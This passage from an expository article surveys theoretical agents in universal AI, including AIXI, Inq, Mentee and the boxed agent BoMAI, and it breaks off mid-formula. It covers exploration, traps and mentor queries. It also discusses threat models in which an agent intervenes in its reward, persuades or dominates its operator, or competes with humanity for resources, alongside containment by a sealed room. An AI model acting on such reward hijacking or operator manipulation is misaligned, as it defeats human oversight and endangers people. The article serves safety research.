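# Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents in universal artificial intelligence

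## Bayesian agents that can face any computable world

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of what an agent could achieve with unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge of its surroundings. Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced its central agent, AIXI, in 2000. Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents, a branch of this theory, learn from rewards as AIXI does, but they act cautiously in unfamiliar situations and can let a mentor choose their action. The mentor is a human or a policy that people already trust. Michael K. Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, published the first of these designs with Badri Vellambi and Hutter in 2019, and more designs appeared up to 2026.

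No computer could run these agents as defined. Their purpose is to let people prove things about them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) defend this approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that "future AI" is too vague to analyse, and that claims about its safety are hand-waving until someone replaces it with a definite algorithm, even one that can't be run.

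### Histories, policies and world-models

At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The actions, observations and rewards come from finite sets. In the 2019 design, for instance, the action is a short text on a screen, and a human operator types back another short text and a reward.

The record of everything up to the present, $h_{<t}$, is the history. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, from the history so far. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the other side of the exchange: it gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history and the latest action. A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible history, as Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*,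 write it:

$$P^\pi_\nu(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The agent does not know which world-model is true. It starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of world-models, and gives each a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, with the weights adding up to one. As percepts come in, it shifts belief by Bayes' rule towards the models that predicted them well:

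$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\prod_{k<t}\nu'(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

The policy does not appear in the posterior because it contributes the same factor to the probability of a history under every world-model. This factor cancels, so only the world's responses count as evidence.

For example, suppose the class contains two world-models, each with prior 0.5. The agent acts and a lamp lights up, which one model predicted with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. Multiplying each prior by the matching prediction gives 0.45 and 0.15. Their sum, 0.60, is the probability that the agent itself gave to the lamp lighting up, and dividing by it gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. If the lamp lights up again under the same predictions, the posteriors become 0.9 and 0.1.

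Each time the lamp lights, the odds in favour of the better model triple. If that model began with a weight of one in a thousand, it would have more than half of the total weight after the lamp had lit seven times. A model with a prior weight of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the agent observed. The theorems about these agents therefore assume that the true environment, $\mu$, is in the class, and several of them depend on the size of its prior weight $w(\mu)$.

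What the agent wants is reward over time. The value of a policy in a world-model is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front only keeps the value on the same scale as the rewards, so a policy that earns 0.7 at every step has a value of 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the present step adds 0.01 to the value, and the agent looks ahead roughly a hundred steps. The 2019 agent does not discount. It sums the remaining rewards in the current episode and ignores everything later.

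### Worlds without a way back

Most reinforcement learning theory makes stronger assumptions about the environment. It assumes a finite number of states, where what can happen next depends only on the present state (the Markov property). Often it also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state back to any other. In an ergodic environment, the agent loses only time when it makes a mistake, so it can try everything, see what happens, and return.

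Cohen and Hutter drop both assumptions. They concede that a weak agent in a simple setting could stay safe by taking only actions it has seen a mentor take in the same state. This rule fails in a complex environment because states rarely repeat. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe when the mentor took it may no longer be safe. Cohen and Hutter's world-models therefore depend on the entire history.

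Without the assumption of ergodicity, an environment can contain traps, states from which the agent can never regain high reward, such as when a robot has driven off a cliff. Earlier researchers built policies that hold up in the worst case, but they mostly assumed that the agent already knew, to within some error, how every state leads to every other. Cohen and Hutter point out that to acquire this knowledge, the agent would have to observe each of the failures the policy is meant to prevent.

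Ordinary Bayesian planning gives limited protection against traps because it averages over world-models. Suppose the agent has the posterior of 0.75 and 0.25 from the lamp example, and pulling a lever leads to a value of 0.9 in the first world-model and to a trap, with value 0, in the second. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0.6 in both. The average value of pulling is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is more than 0.6, so a Bayesian maximizer pulls the lever even though it assigns a probability of 0.25 to never receiving any reward again. This choice maximizes expected reward, but the designers may have wanted a more careful agent.

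### The universal prior and AIXI

Hutter's class of world-models includes every world that a computer program could describe. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, gives some weight to every lower semicomputable environment and more weight to those with shorter programs. Each additional bit roughly halves the weight, so a world whose shortest program is twenty bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

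In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call a probability "lower semicomputable" if a program can produce ever better underestimates of it that converge on the right value. The class has to be this wide because no algorithm can separate the programs that yield proper probability distributions from those that stop producing predictions at some point. The mixture includes both kinds, so its probabilities can add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, in effect the agent's death.

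AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under this prior. It considers every such world, updates by Bayes' rule, and plans as far ahead as its discounting reaches. It needs no separate instruction to explore, since an action that would provide useful information already has a high expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the incomputable theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. The paper specifies that no agent does better on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

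The theory is useful for questions of safety because its hypothesis class is so broad. If physical processes are computable, as most people in the field suppose, then AIXI's hypotheses include the real world, along with its human operators and the machinery that delivers the reward.

### Why a reward maximizer might interfere with its reward

Reward causes trouble because designers use a high number to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent's objective is the number itself. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent whose task is to put an apricot on a plate and whose overseers press a button when it has done so. The designers care about the apricot, but the agent's objective is the signal that the button sends, and a capable agent has other ways to produce that signal.

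Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent may be unable to infer what determines its reward. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on the number entered into the computer. As long as the operators enter honest numbers, both models assign the same probability to every reward the agent has seen. Bayes' rule then multiplies both models' weights by the same factor at each step, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however long the history grows. No reward can refute the second model, because every reward arrives as a number that something entered.

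The agent could separate the two models by bringing about a case in which they disagree, for example by getting a 1 entered while the operators are plainly dissatisfied. Whether it has reason to do so depends on how much value it could lose or gain. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per step, that $\gamma$ is 0.999, and that the test takes one step. If satisfaction counts, the agent loses that step's reward, which lowers its value by 0.0007. If the number counts, it can hold the reward at 1 from then on and gains 0.3. With these invented figures, the test is worthwhile once the agent gives the model in which the number counts a probability of about one in 430. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$, which hardly looks beyond the next few steps, the possible loss is 0.35, and the test is worthwhile only if that probability is above 54 per cent.

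A long-term maximizer that has run the test and found that the number is what counts has a strong incentive to control the number permanently. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular summary of the 2022 paper in The Conversation, argues that the agent can always use more energy to protect the channel from asteroids or from people who might interfere with it, so it competes with humanity for all usable energy. Cohen and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that hijacking the reward is the correct behaviour for a reward maximizer that is able to do it, and that AIXI would eventually do so.

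The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no large built-in bias against the model in which the entered number is what counts.
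- The experiment that would separate the two models is possible, and cheap according to both.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win. (The weaker one here is us.)

Some of these assumptions are easier to deny than others, and Cohen says where they might fail. A program that has only seen chessboards may well have a large bias against the second model, because "reward comes from winning" is a much shorter description than one that mentions the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. He expects that bias to fade for agents that work in the wider economy. A short planning horizon undermines the claim that the agent loses little by running the experiment, as the figures for $\gamma = 0.5$ suggest. Shutting the agent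 and its operator in a sealed room gives a theoretical argument against interference from outside. The boxed agent of 2019 uses both a short horizon and a sealed room. The pessimistic agent of 2020 violates the assumption about rational learning, since it declines experiments that an expected-reward maximizer would run.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

A serious objection challenges the premise underlying all six. Critics argue that training by reward shapes what an agent does but doesn't necessarily make the agent try to get reward. In one of their examples, a chess program that is trying to win at chess will collect plenty of reward without representing where reward comes from. They also point out that people learn partly from dopamine, yet most don't spend their lives maximizing it.

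Cohen's essay answers with a case in which an agent indifferent to reward would do poorly. The agent faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence about what counts as success, form ideas about what produces it, and act on them. Cohen regards this as deliberate pursuit of reward, and he expects an agent that has found the strategy effective in new games to try it elsewhere. He rejects the comparison with people because evolution gave humans many drives directly. Sexual attraction, for example, comes before any rewarding experience of it, so humans are poor evidence about a system that learns only from its reward.

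Cohen presents the matter as settled, which seems too strong. His example shows that a versatile learner has to model where reward comes from, but not that it would want the reward from a rigged score. A player can study the scoreboard closely to learn the game and still have no interest in hacking it, and such a player would behave differently from a reward maximizer in the situations that matter here. A theorem about ideal agents will not settle which of the two training produces in real systems.

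The objection has little force for AIXI and its relatives, since they maximize expected reward by definition, but it does bear on how far conclusions about them apply to trained systems. A competing idea is that better-designed reward functions could remove the incentive to tamper with reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents that alter the program that computes their reward, and cites the rats in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment as a precedent. In that experiment, an electrode directly stimulated the brain's pleasure centre. Cohen objects that the remedy Tom Everitt and colleagues offer for tampering with the program's inputs requires an agent that already knows its environment, and a universal agent by construction lacks that knowledge.

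### What the mentor is for

The mentor is separate from the operator who provides the rewards. It chooses the action when the agent hands over control, and each step or episode in which it does so is a query. Querying lets the agent follow the mentor's policy without having to compute it. Cohen and Hutter assume only that this policy belongs to a countable set of policies that the agent considers possible, and the agent learns about it from the actions the mentor chooses.

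In Cohen and Hutter's designs, the mentor contributes mainly by acting. Its actions show the agent what consequences they have, and its level of reward is a standard for the agent to reach. The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto actions that look wrong, but Cohen and Hutter see a weakness in this. A sequence of actions can lead to disaster in a way too intricate for the observer to recognise, even though the same observer, acting alone, would never have happened upon that sequence.

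Such a mentor is meant to help with two problems. First, an agent in a world with traps has to learn from experience, but some experiences end the learning, so it needs a way to learn enough to act well without running a fatal experiment. Second, even an agent that had learned a great deal would still need a way to avoid harms that no one has specified, because designers in a complex world cannot list every bad outcome and forbid them all in advance.

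## Why a learner that explores everything cannot be safe

Between 2010 and 2020, researchers studying agents whose environment could be any computable one found that a Bayesian agent such as AIXI may explore too little to learn how to act well. They also found that, under mild conditions, an agent that explores enough to be sure of acting well will eventually be destroyed or lose most of its ability to act.

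### A Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this for every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because people usually assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between learning and collecting reward.

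*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. The first button always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to the second button never giving a reward, and spreads the rest over the steps at which the rewards could start, with earlier steps more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9.

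At the first step, the agent assigns probability 0.25 to the second button already giving reward. If it presses that button and gets nothing, it can go back to the first button, but losing a step reduces its value to 0.45. Pressing the second button is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from staying with the first button, so the agent explores.

Suppose the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that this button will never give a reward is now 102/103. Even if every other hypothesis predicted the maximum reward, another press would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The agent presses the first button from then on. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could have had.

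The agent has made no mistake by its own standard. AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and Genewein and colleagues contrast it with agents that get a bonus for novelty. But this expectation comes from the agent's beliefs, and once the agent stops exploring, it no longer collects the evidence that could correct them. AIXI's predictions about the actions it takes converge on the truth, as Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), but its predictions about the actions it avoids may stay wrong forever.

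### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter built an extreme case of this problem, which they call the dogmatic prior. Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all world-models, weighted by a universal prior, that the agent uses to make predictions. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. Then define a world-model $\nu$ that makes the same predictions as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but predicts a reward of 0 forever once the agent takes any other action. Finally, combine the two, with a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

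$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This new mixture is still universal, since every environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior weight on $\nu$ at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent leaves $\pi$, it expects no reward with that probability and a value of at most 1 otherwise, so leaving is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. As long as the value of following $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes.

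With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that disobedience would bring endless zero reward, so it expects disobedience to be worth at most 0.091. It will therefore stay with a policy worth 0.2 even if another policy would bring 0.9. It would have to disobey to get evidence against its belief, and it won't disobey while it holds that belief.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent predicts the bits of a sequence and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the possible reward. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior copies this policy, so it does worse than random guessing. The original proof needs $\xi$ to be in the model class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) removes this requirement by pairing each environment with a punishing version of it.

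Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A universal prior depends on the reference computer used to measure program length, and a computer that yields the dogmatic prior can be simple to describe if $\pi$ is simple. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the choice of computer. Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal is therefore very little help in predicting how much it will explore. The punishing model would be equally effective at keeping an agent to a good policy or a bad one.

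### Optimism as a cure

Optimism is one way to make an agent explore more. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that keeps a finite set of models $\mathcal{M}_t$ and judges each policy by the most favourable of them:

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_\pi \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The agent acts on whichever of its models predicts the highest reward. If the prediction is right, the agent does well. If it is wrong, the agent drops the model, though in a random environment it does so only once the model has become implausible. With a finite set of models, this can happen only a limited number of times. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) had already proved that such an agent eventually acts optimally for any finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one, whereas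 an ordinary Bayesian agent can fail to do so.

Suppose the optimist faces the two buttons with 1,002 models: the second button starts to give a reward of 1 at one of the steps from 0 to 1,000, or never. At every step up to 1,000, some surviving model predicts that pressing the second button now will give a reward, so the optimist presses it. If the button never gives a reward, the optimist misses the first button's reward 1,001 times before it switches. In general, the bound on an optimist's errors grows in proportion to the number of models. Sunehag and Hutter reduce this bound by building many environments from a smaller number of partial "laws", so that the bound grows only with the number of laws.

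An optimistic agent chooses the option with the highest plausible return, which is not always the most uncertain one. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent chooses the second, although there is more to learn about the first. It would prefer an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 to either of these, because that option's return could be higher. The agent in Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic AIXI* applies the same idea to several priors at once, so its behaviour depends less on any single prior.

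An optimist judges an action by how good it might be and ignores how bad it might be. In the earlier lever example, pulling the lever leads either to a value of 0.9 or to a trap, while leaving it alone is worth 0.6. The optimist pulls the lever as long as its set includes the model in which doing so leads to 0.9, even if the trap is far more likely.

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general. In an example from Hutter, one action leads forever to maximal reward and another to minimal reward, and the agent has no information about which is which. They suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some model, and then be optimistic about the rest. In Hutter's example this would rule out both actions, and the agent would have to consider both again. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent replaces the optimistic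 agent's maximum over models with a minimum.

### Asymptotic optimality and Inq

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually learns to act optimally in whichever environment of a class it is in. Lattimore and Hutter proposed a strong and a weak version of this definition. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve in the true environment from the present moment on. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

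$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

In random environments, this must hold with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the gap to go to zero on average over time, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

Both definitions compare the agent's performance with the best it could achieve from its current situation. Once the agent falls into a trap where every policy earns 0, the gap is 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem in 2011 and thought it was probably unavoidable in environments with traps.

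They also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. Suppose going up always gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward steps, because each run lowers its value. But in another environment that looks the same to this agent, every further step down gives a reward of 1 after a long enough run. The agent never goes down for long enough to discover this.

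An agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero, for example by doing so with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Random timing alone is not enough, because an environment may reveal some features so rarely that the agent keeps missing them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) solved this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

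For each length $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step plan from which it expects to learn the most, measured by how far the results would shift its posterior. At each step, it follows such a plan with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. It also considers plans that it could have begun a few steps earlier, so it has some chance of completing every plan. The rest of the time, it maximizes expected reward. Inq chooses again at random at each step because committing to long exploratory plans in advance would make its value collapse repeatedly.

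Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided it does not become more and more farsighted. Ordinary discounting by a constant $\gamma$ meets this condition. The proof starts from a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. If Inq kept exploring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain an infinite amount, so its exploration must fade. But exploration fades only when even the most informative plans would yield little new information. By then, Inq can predict the results of any course of action within its horizon and choose the best one.

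Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper that an agent can satisfy this definition without being useful. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 reward from then on would also satisfy it.

### Trying everything, including what is fatal

The 2020 paper shows that self-destruction is more than a flaw in the definition's wording. For example, a robot might earn 0.7 at each step by staying on a road, with the option at any moment to drive off a cliff and earn 0 forever after. A second world could be identical except that the robot earns 1 forever after driving off the cliff. This world is also computable, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well in it.

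Suppose the robot had some chance of never driving off the cliff. It would have the same chance in the second world, because the two worlds look identical until it leaves the road. If it stayed on the road in the second world, it would earn 0.7 forever when it could earn 1. To be optimal there, the robot must therefore drive off the cliff with probability 1, and so it must do the same in the first world. At the bottom of the real cliff, its value and the best possible value are both 0, so it still meets the definition of optimality.

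Asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, however small its prior weight, so the agent must succeed in the second world even if it considers that world very unlikely.

The general theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all environments with computable probabilities, and the true environment is one of them.
- The agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. It allows occasional maximal rewards, but not near-maximal reward over most of the agent's horizon.

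Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps $k$, would cause it with probability greater than some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ whenever a certain type of situation arises. A program must be able to recognise this type of situation, and it must recur infinitely often.

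The proof generalizes the argument about the cliff. Suppose an optimal agent keeps getting the opportunity to try some course of action but tries it only finitely often, say seven times. Then there is a computable world that behaves like the true one until the eighth attempt and gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it never makes the eighth attempt in the second one either, and it falls short of the optimum there at every opportunity. This contradicts its optimality, so the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recurring situation. If one of these actions has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

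A weakly asymptotically optimal agent meets a similar fate. For it, the opportunities have to arise in a positive fraction of all steps.

Under the theorem, the agent can avoid destruction only by losing every opportunity to destroy itself, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. A chess program can play just as well without being able to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities to become incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues note that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction. The theorem also does not specify when the destruction would happen, so an agent could work well for a very long time first.

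The paper includes a small experiment in a 10-by-10 grid where some cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, explored until they fell into a trap. Thompson sampling picks a world-model at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that model were true. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain is large enough. Leike and Hutter had already warned that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

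### A lower target

One response is to give up asymptotic optimality and return to a Bayesian agent, which stops exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem. But when the agent stops depends on its prior. An unlucky prior can make it settle for very little reward, as the dogmatic prior does, and can also make it accept a considerable risk of a trap, as in the lever example.

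Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a lower target, which is to do at least as well as a mentor in the long run:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0$$

An agent could reach this target by always letting the mentor act, but then it would use up the mentor's time and could never do better than the mentor. The paper therefore adds a second requirement, that the probability of a query goes to zero. Its agent, Mentee, meets both requirements by leaving exploration to the mentor and querying more often when it expects to learn more.

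The new target demands less because the agent no longer has to rule out that some untried action leads to extremely high reward. It only has to learn what happens when the mentor acts, and a trustworthy mentor does not take disastrous actions just to learn their effects. The agent may still do better than the mentor, but it has no guarantee of finding the best policy. It is also not completely safe, because it could misjudge an unfamiliar action and fall into a trap while pursuing reward. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for general environments that would not doom the agent.

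Their theorem appeared a year after the boxed agent of 2019, which already left its exploration to a human mentor. The theorem gave a general argument for that design choice.

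## A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode (2019)

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is a variant of AIXI that works in separate episodes inside a sealed room. It maximizes reward in the current episode and gives no weight to anything later. Cohen and colleagues designed it so that even a very capable agent would have no reason to seek power outside the room, a property they call unambitiousness.

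### The room and the door

The computer shares a room with the human operator who answers its texts and enters its rewards. The room's only door stays locked throughout each episode of $m$ steps, and no information can leave during that time. The computer has no network connection and runs a formally verified operating system.

The operator can end the episode at any time by pressing a button. The computer then gives the agent an empty observation and a reward of 0 for every remaining step, after which the door opens and the operator can leave. The next episode begins when an operator comes back and starts it, which locks the door again. A time limit keeps any episode from going on forever.

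Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent has been earning 0.7 per step. If it persuades the operator to leave after 40 steps, it earns 28 in total instead of a possible 70. Rewards are never negative, so the agent can't gain by getting the door opened early.

The operator gives the reward because no program can yet score some tasks, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a promising research agenda. For simpler tasks, an automatic system could give the reward. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure. The mentor is a different person, who takes over the agent's side of the conversation for entire episodes.

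The argument that BoMAI is unambitious depends on the order of events. BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. Those actions can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door has opened. By then BoMAI has received all of the episode's rewards, so nothing that happens outside can increase them.

The argument depends on both the room and the short horizon. An agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would increase its reward in those episodes. An agent that cared only about the current episode but had internet access could find helpers and get control of its reward before the episode ended.

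Cohen and colleagues also present the argument as a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show what can influence what. The agent's actions affect the state of the room, and the room affects the outside world only between episodes, so no path leads from an episode's actions through the outside world to that episode's rewards. The paper presents BoMAI as an exception to Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power. The agent may still seek power over the operator inside the room, since the operator decides the reward.

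### Planning with a single world-model

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI selects the world-model with the highest posterior weight and finds the policy that would earn the most reward in it:

$$\hat\nu^{(i)} \in \arg\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<i}), \qquad \pi^*_i \in \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \,\middle|\, h_{<i}\right]$$

Here $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$, and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of that episode.

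AIXI averages over all its world-models, but BoMAI plans with only the one that has the highest weight. In the lever example, where one model with weight 0.75 predicts a good result and another with weight 0.25 predicts a trap, BoMAI would plan as if the trap did not exist, and it would do the same if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. The advantage is that the designers have only one model to consider. If that model gives BoMAI no reason to influence the outside world, its plans won't aim to do so.

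### When the mentor takes over

Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect to learn by letting the mentor act. This requires a second set of hypotheses, a countable class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies the mentor might be following, each with a positive prior weight. BoMAI updates these weights only after episodes in which the mentor chose the actions. The joint weight of a world-model $\nu$ and a mentor policy $\pi$ is the product of their separate weights.

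The expected information gain measures how far an episode under the mentor would shift these joint weights:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M},\,\pi\in\mathcal{P}} w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i+1})\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i+1})}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i})}\right]$$

The expectation runs over everything that could happen if the mentor acted in episode $i$, with the probabilities that the agent's current beliefs imply. The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. It is zero if the episode changes nothing and grows as the beliefs move further. BoMAI hands the episode to the mentor with probability

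$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \kappa\,\mathrm{IG}(h_{<i})\},$$

where the exploration constant $\kappa$ turns information into a probability.

For example, suppose the agent already knows the mentor's policy and has two world-models left, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. Under the first, the mentor's next episode has a 0.9 chance of success, and under the second, a 0.3 chance. A success would move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and a failure would move them to 0.3 and 0.7. The expected information gain is 0.24 bits, so with $\kappa = 2$ the agent queries with 48 per cent probability. Once the weights reach 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is about 0.015 bits and the query probability is 3 per cent.

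An agent can also gain information about the mentor. Even if it knows exactly how the world responds to every action, it will keep querying while it is unsure what the mentor would do.

### Matching the mentor's reward

The theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$ and the mentor's true policy is in $\mathcal{P}$. They also assume that both priors have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Under these assumptions, the query probability goes to zero with probability 1.

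Cohen and colleagues then prove that the predictions of the selected model become accurate. With probability 1,

$$\max_{\bar h_i}\left|P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i}) - P^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(\bar h_i\mid h_{<i})\right| \to 0 \quad\text{as } i\to\infty,$$

where $\bar h_i$ ranges over every possible course of the episode. This holds when $\pi$ is the mentor's policy and also when $\pi$ is the agent's own plan.

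The proof for the mentor's policy starts from the fact that the posterior weight of the truth, meaning the true environment paired with the mentor's true policy, never sinks towards zero. With probability 1 it stays above some positive number $z$. Suppose now that the selected model is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ about the probability of some course of the episode. The selected model has at least as much weight as the true environment, so the agent's mixture of beliefs must give this course a probability of at least $z\varepsilon$. If the episode did take this course, the odds between the two models would change by a factor of at least $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the agent would have learned something. The expected gain is therefore at least

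$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^3\,\varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

An error of a given size thus keeps the query probability above a fixed level. Since the query probability goes to zero, errors of that size must eventually stop.

With $z = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, this level is about one in 7.6 million, so the proof allows the agent to be wrong by ten percentage points while hardly ever asking for help. The agent also doesn't know $z$, so, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it can't use its expected information gain to calculate how accurate its predictions are.

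The accuracy of the agent's predictions for its own plans follows from a theorem Hutter proved in 2009. A predictor that always uses its most probable hypothesis converges on the truth, provided it gave the truth a positive weight at the start.

These results imply that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn. The agent selects the plan with the highest value in its model, so in that model the plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's policy. If the model's estimates of the two values are each off by at most 0.5, the plan's true value can be at most 1 below that of the mentor's policy. This possible shortfall disappears as the estimates improve.

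Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task the operator rewards. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it is weak if the mentor is bad at the task. They expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, since no person learns everything their observations could teach them. They suggest that, given enough relevant data, it could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor knew little about cancer. This is speculation, and the theorem gives only a lower limit on performance. They also suggest that many copies of the agent could share one mentor, or that people could dismiss the mentor once satisfied with the agent's work.

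### The same rule without episodes

BoMAI queries for whole episodes, which keeps the rule simple. The 2020 "Curiosity" paper extends the rule to its agent Mentee, which lives one continuous life. Mentee can't wait for the start of an episode, so it considers handing over control for stretches of every length. Let $G_m(h)$ be the information it expects to gain if the mentor acts for $m$ steps after history $h$. The query probability at step $t$ is

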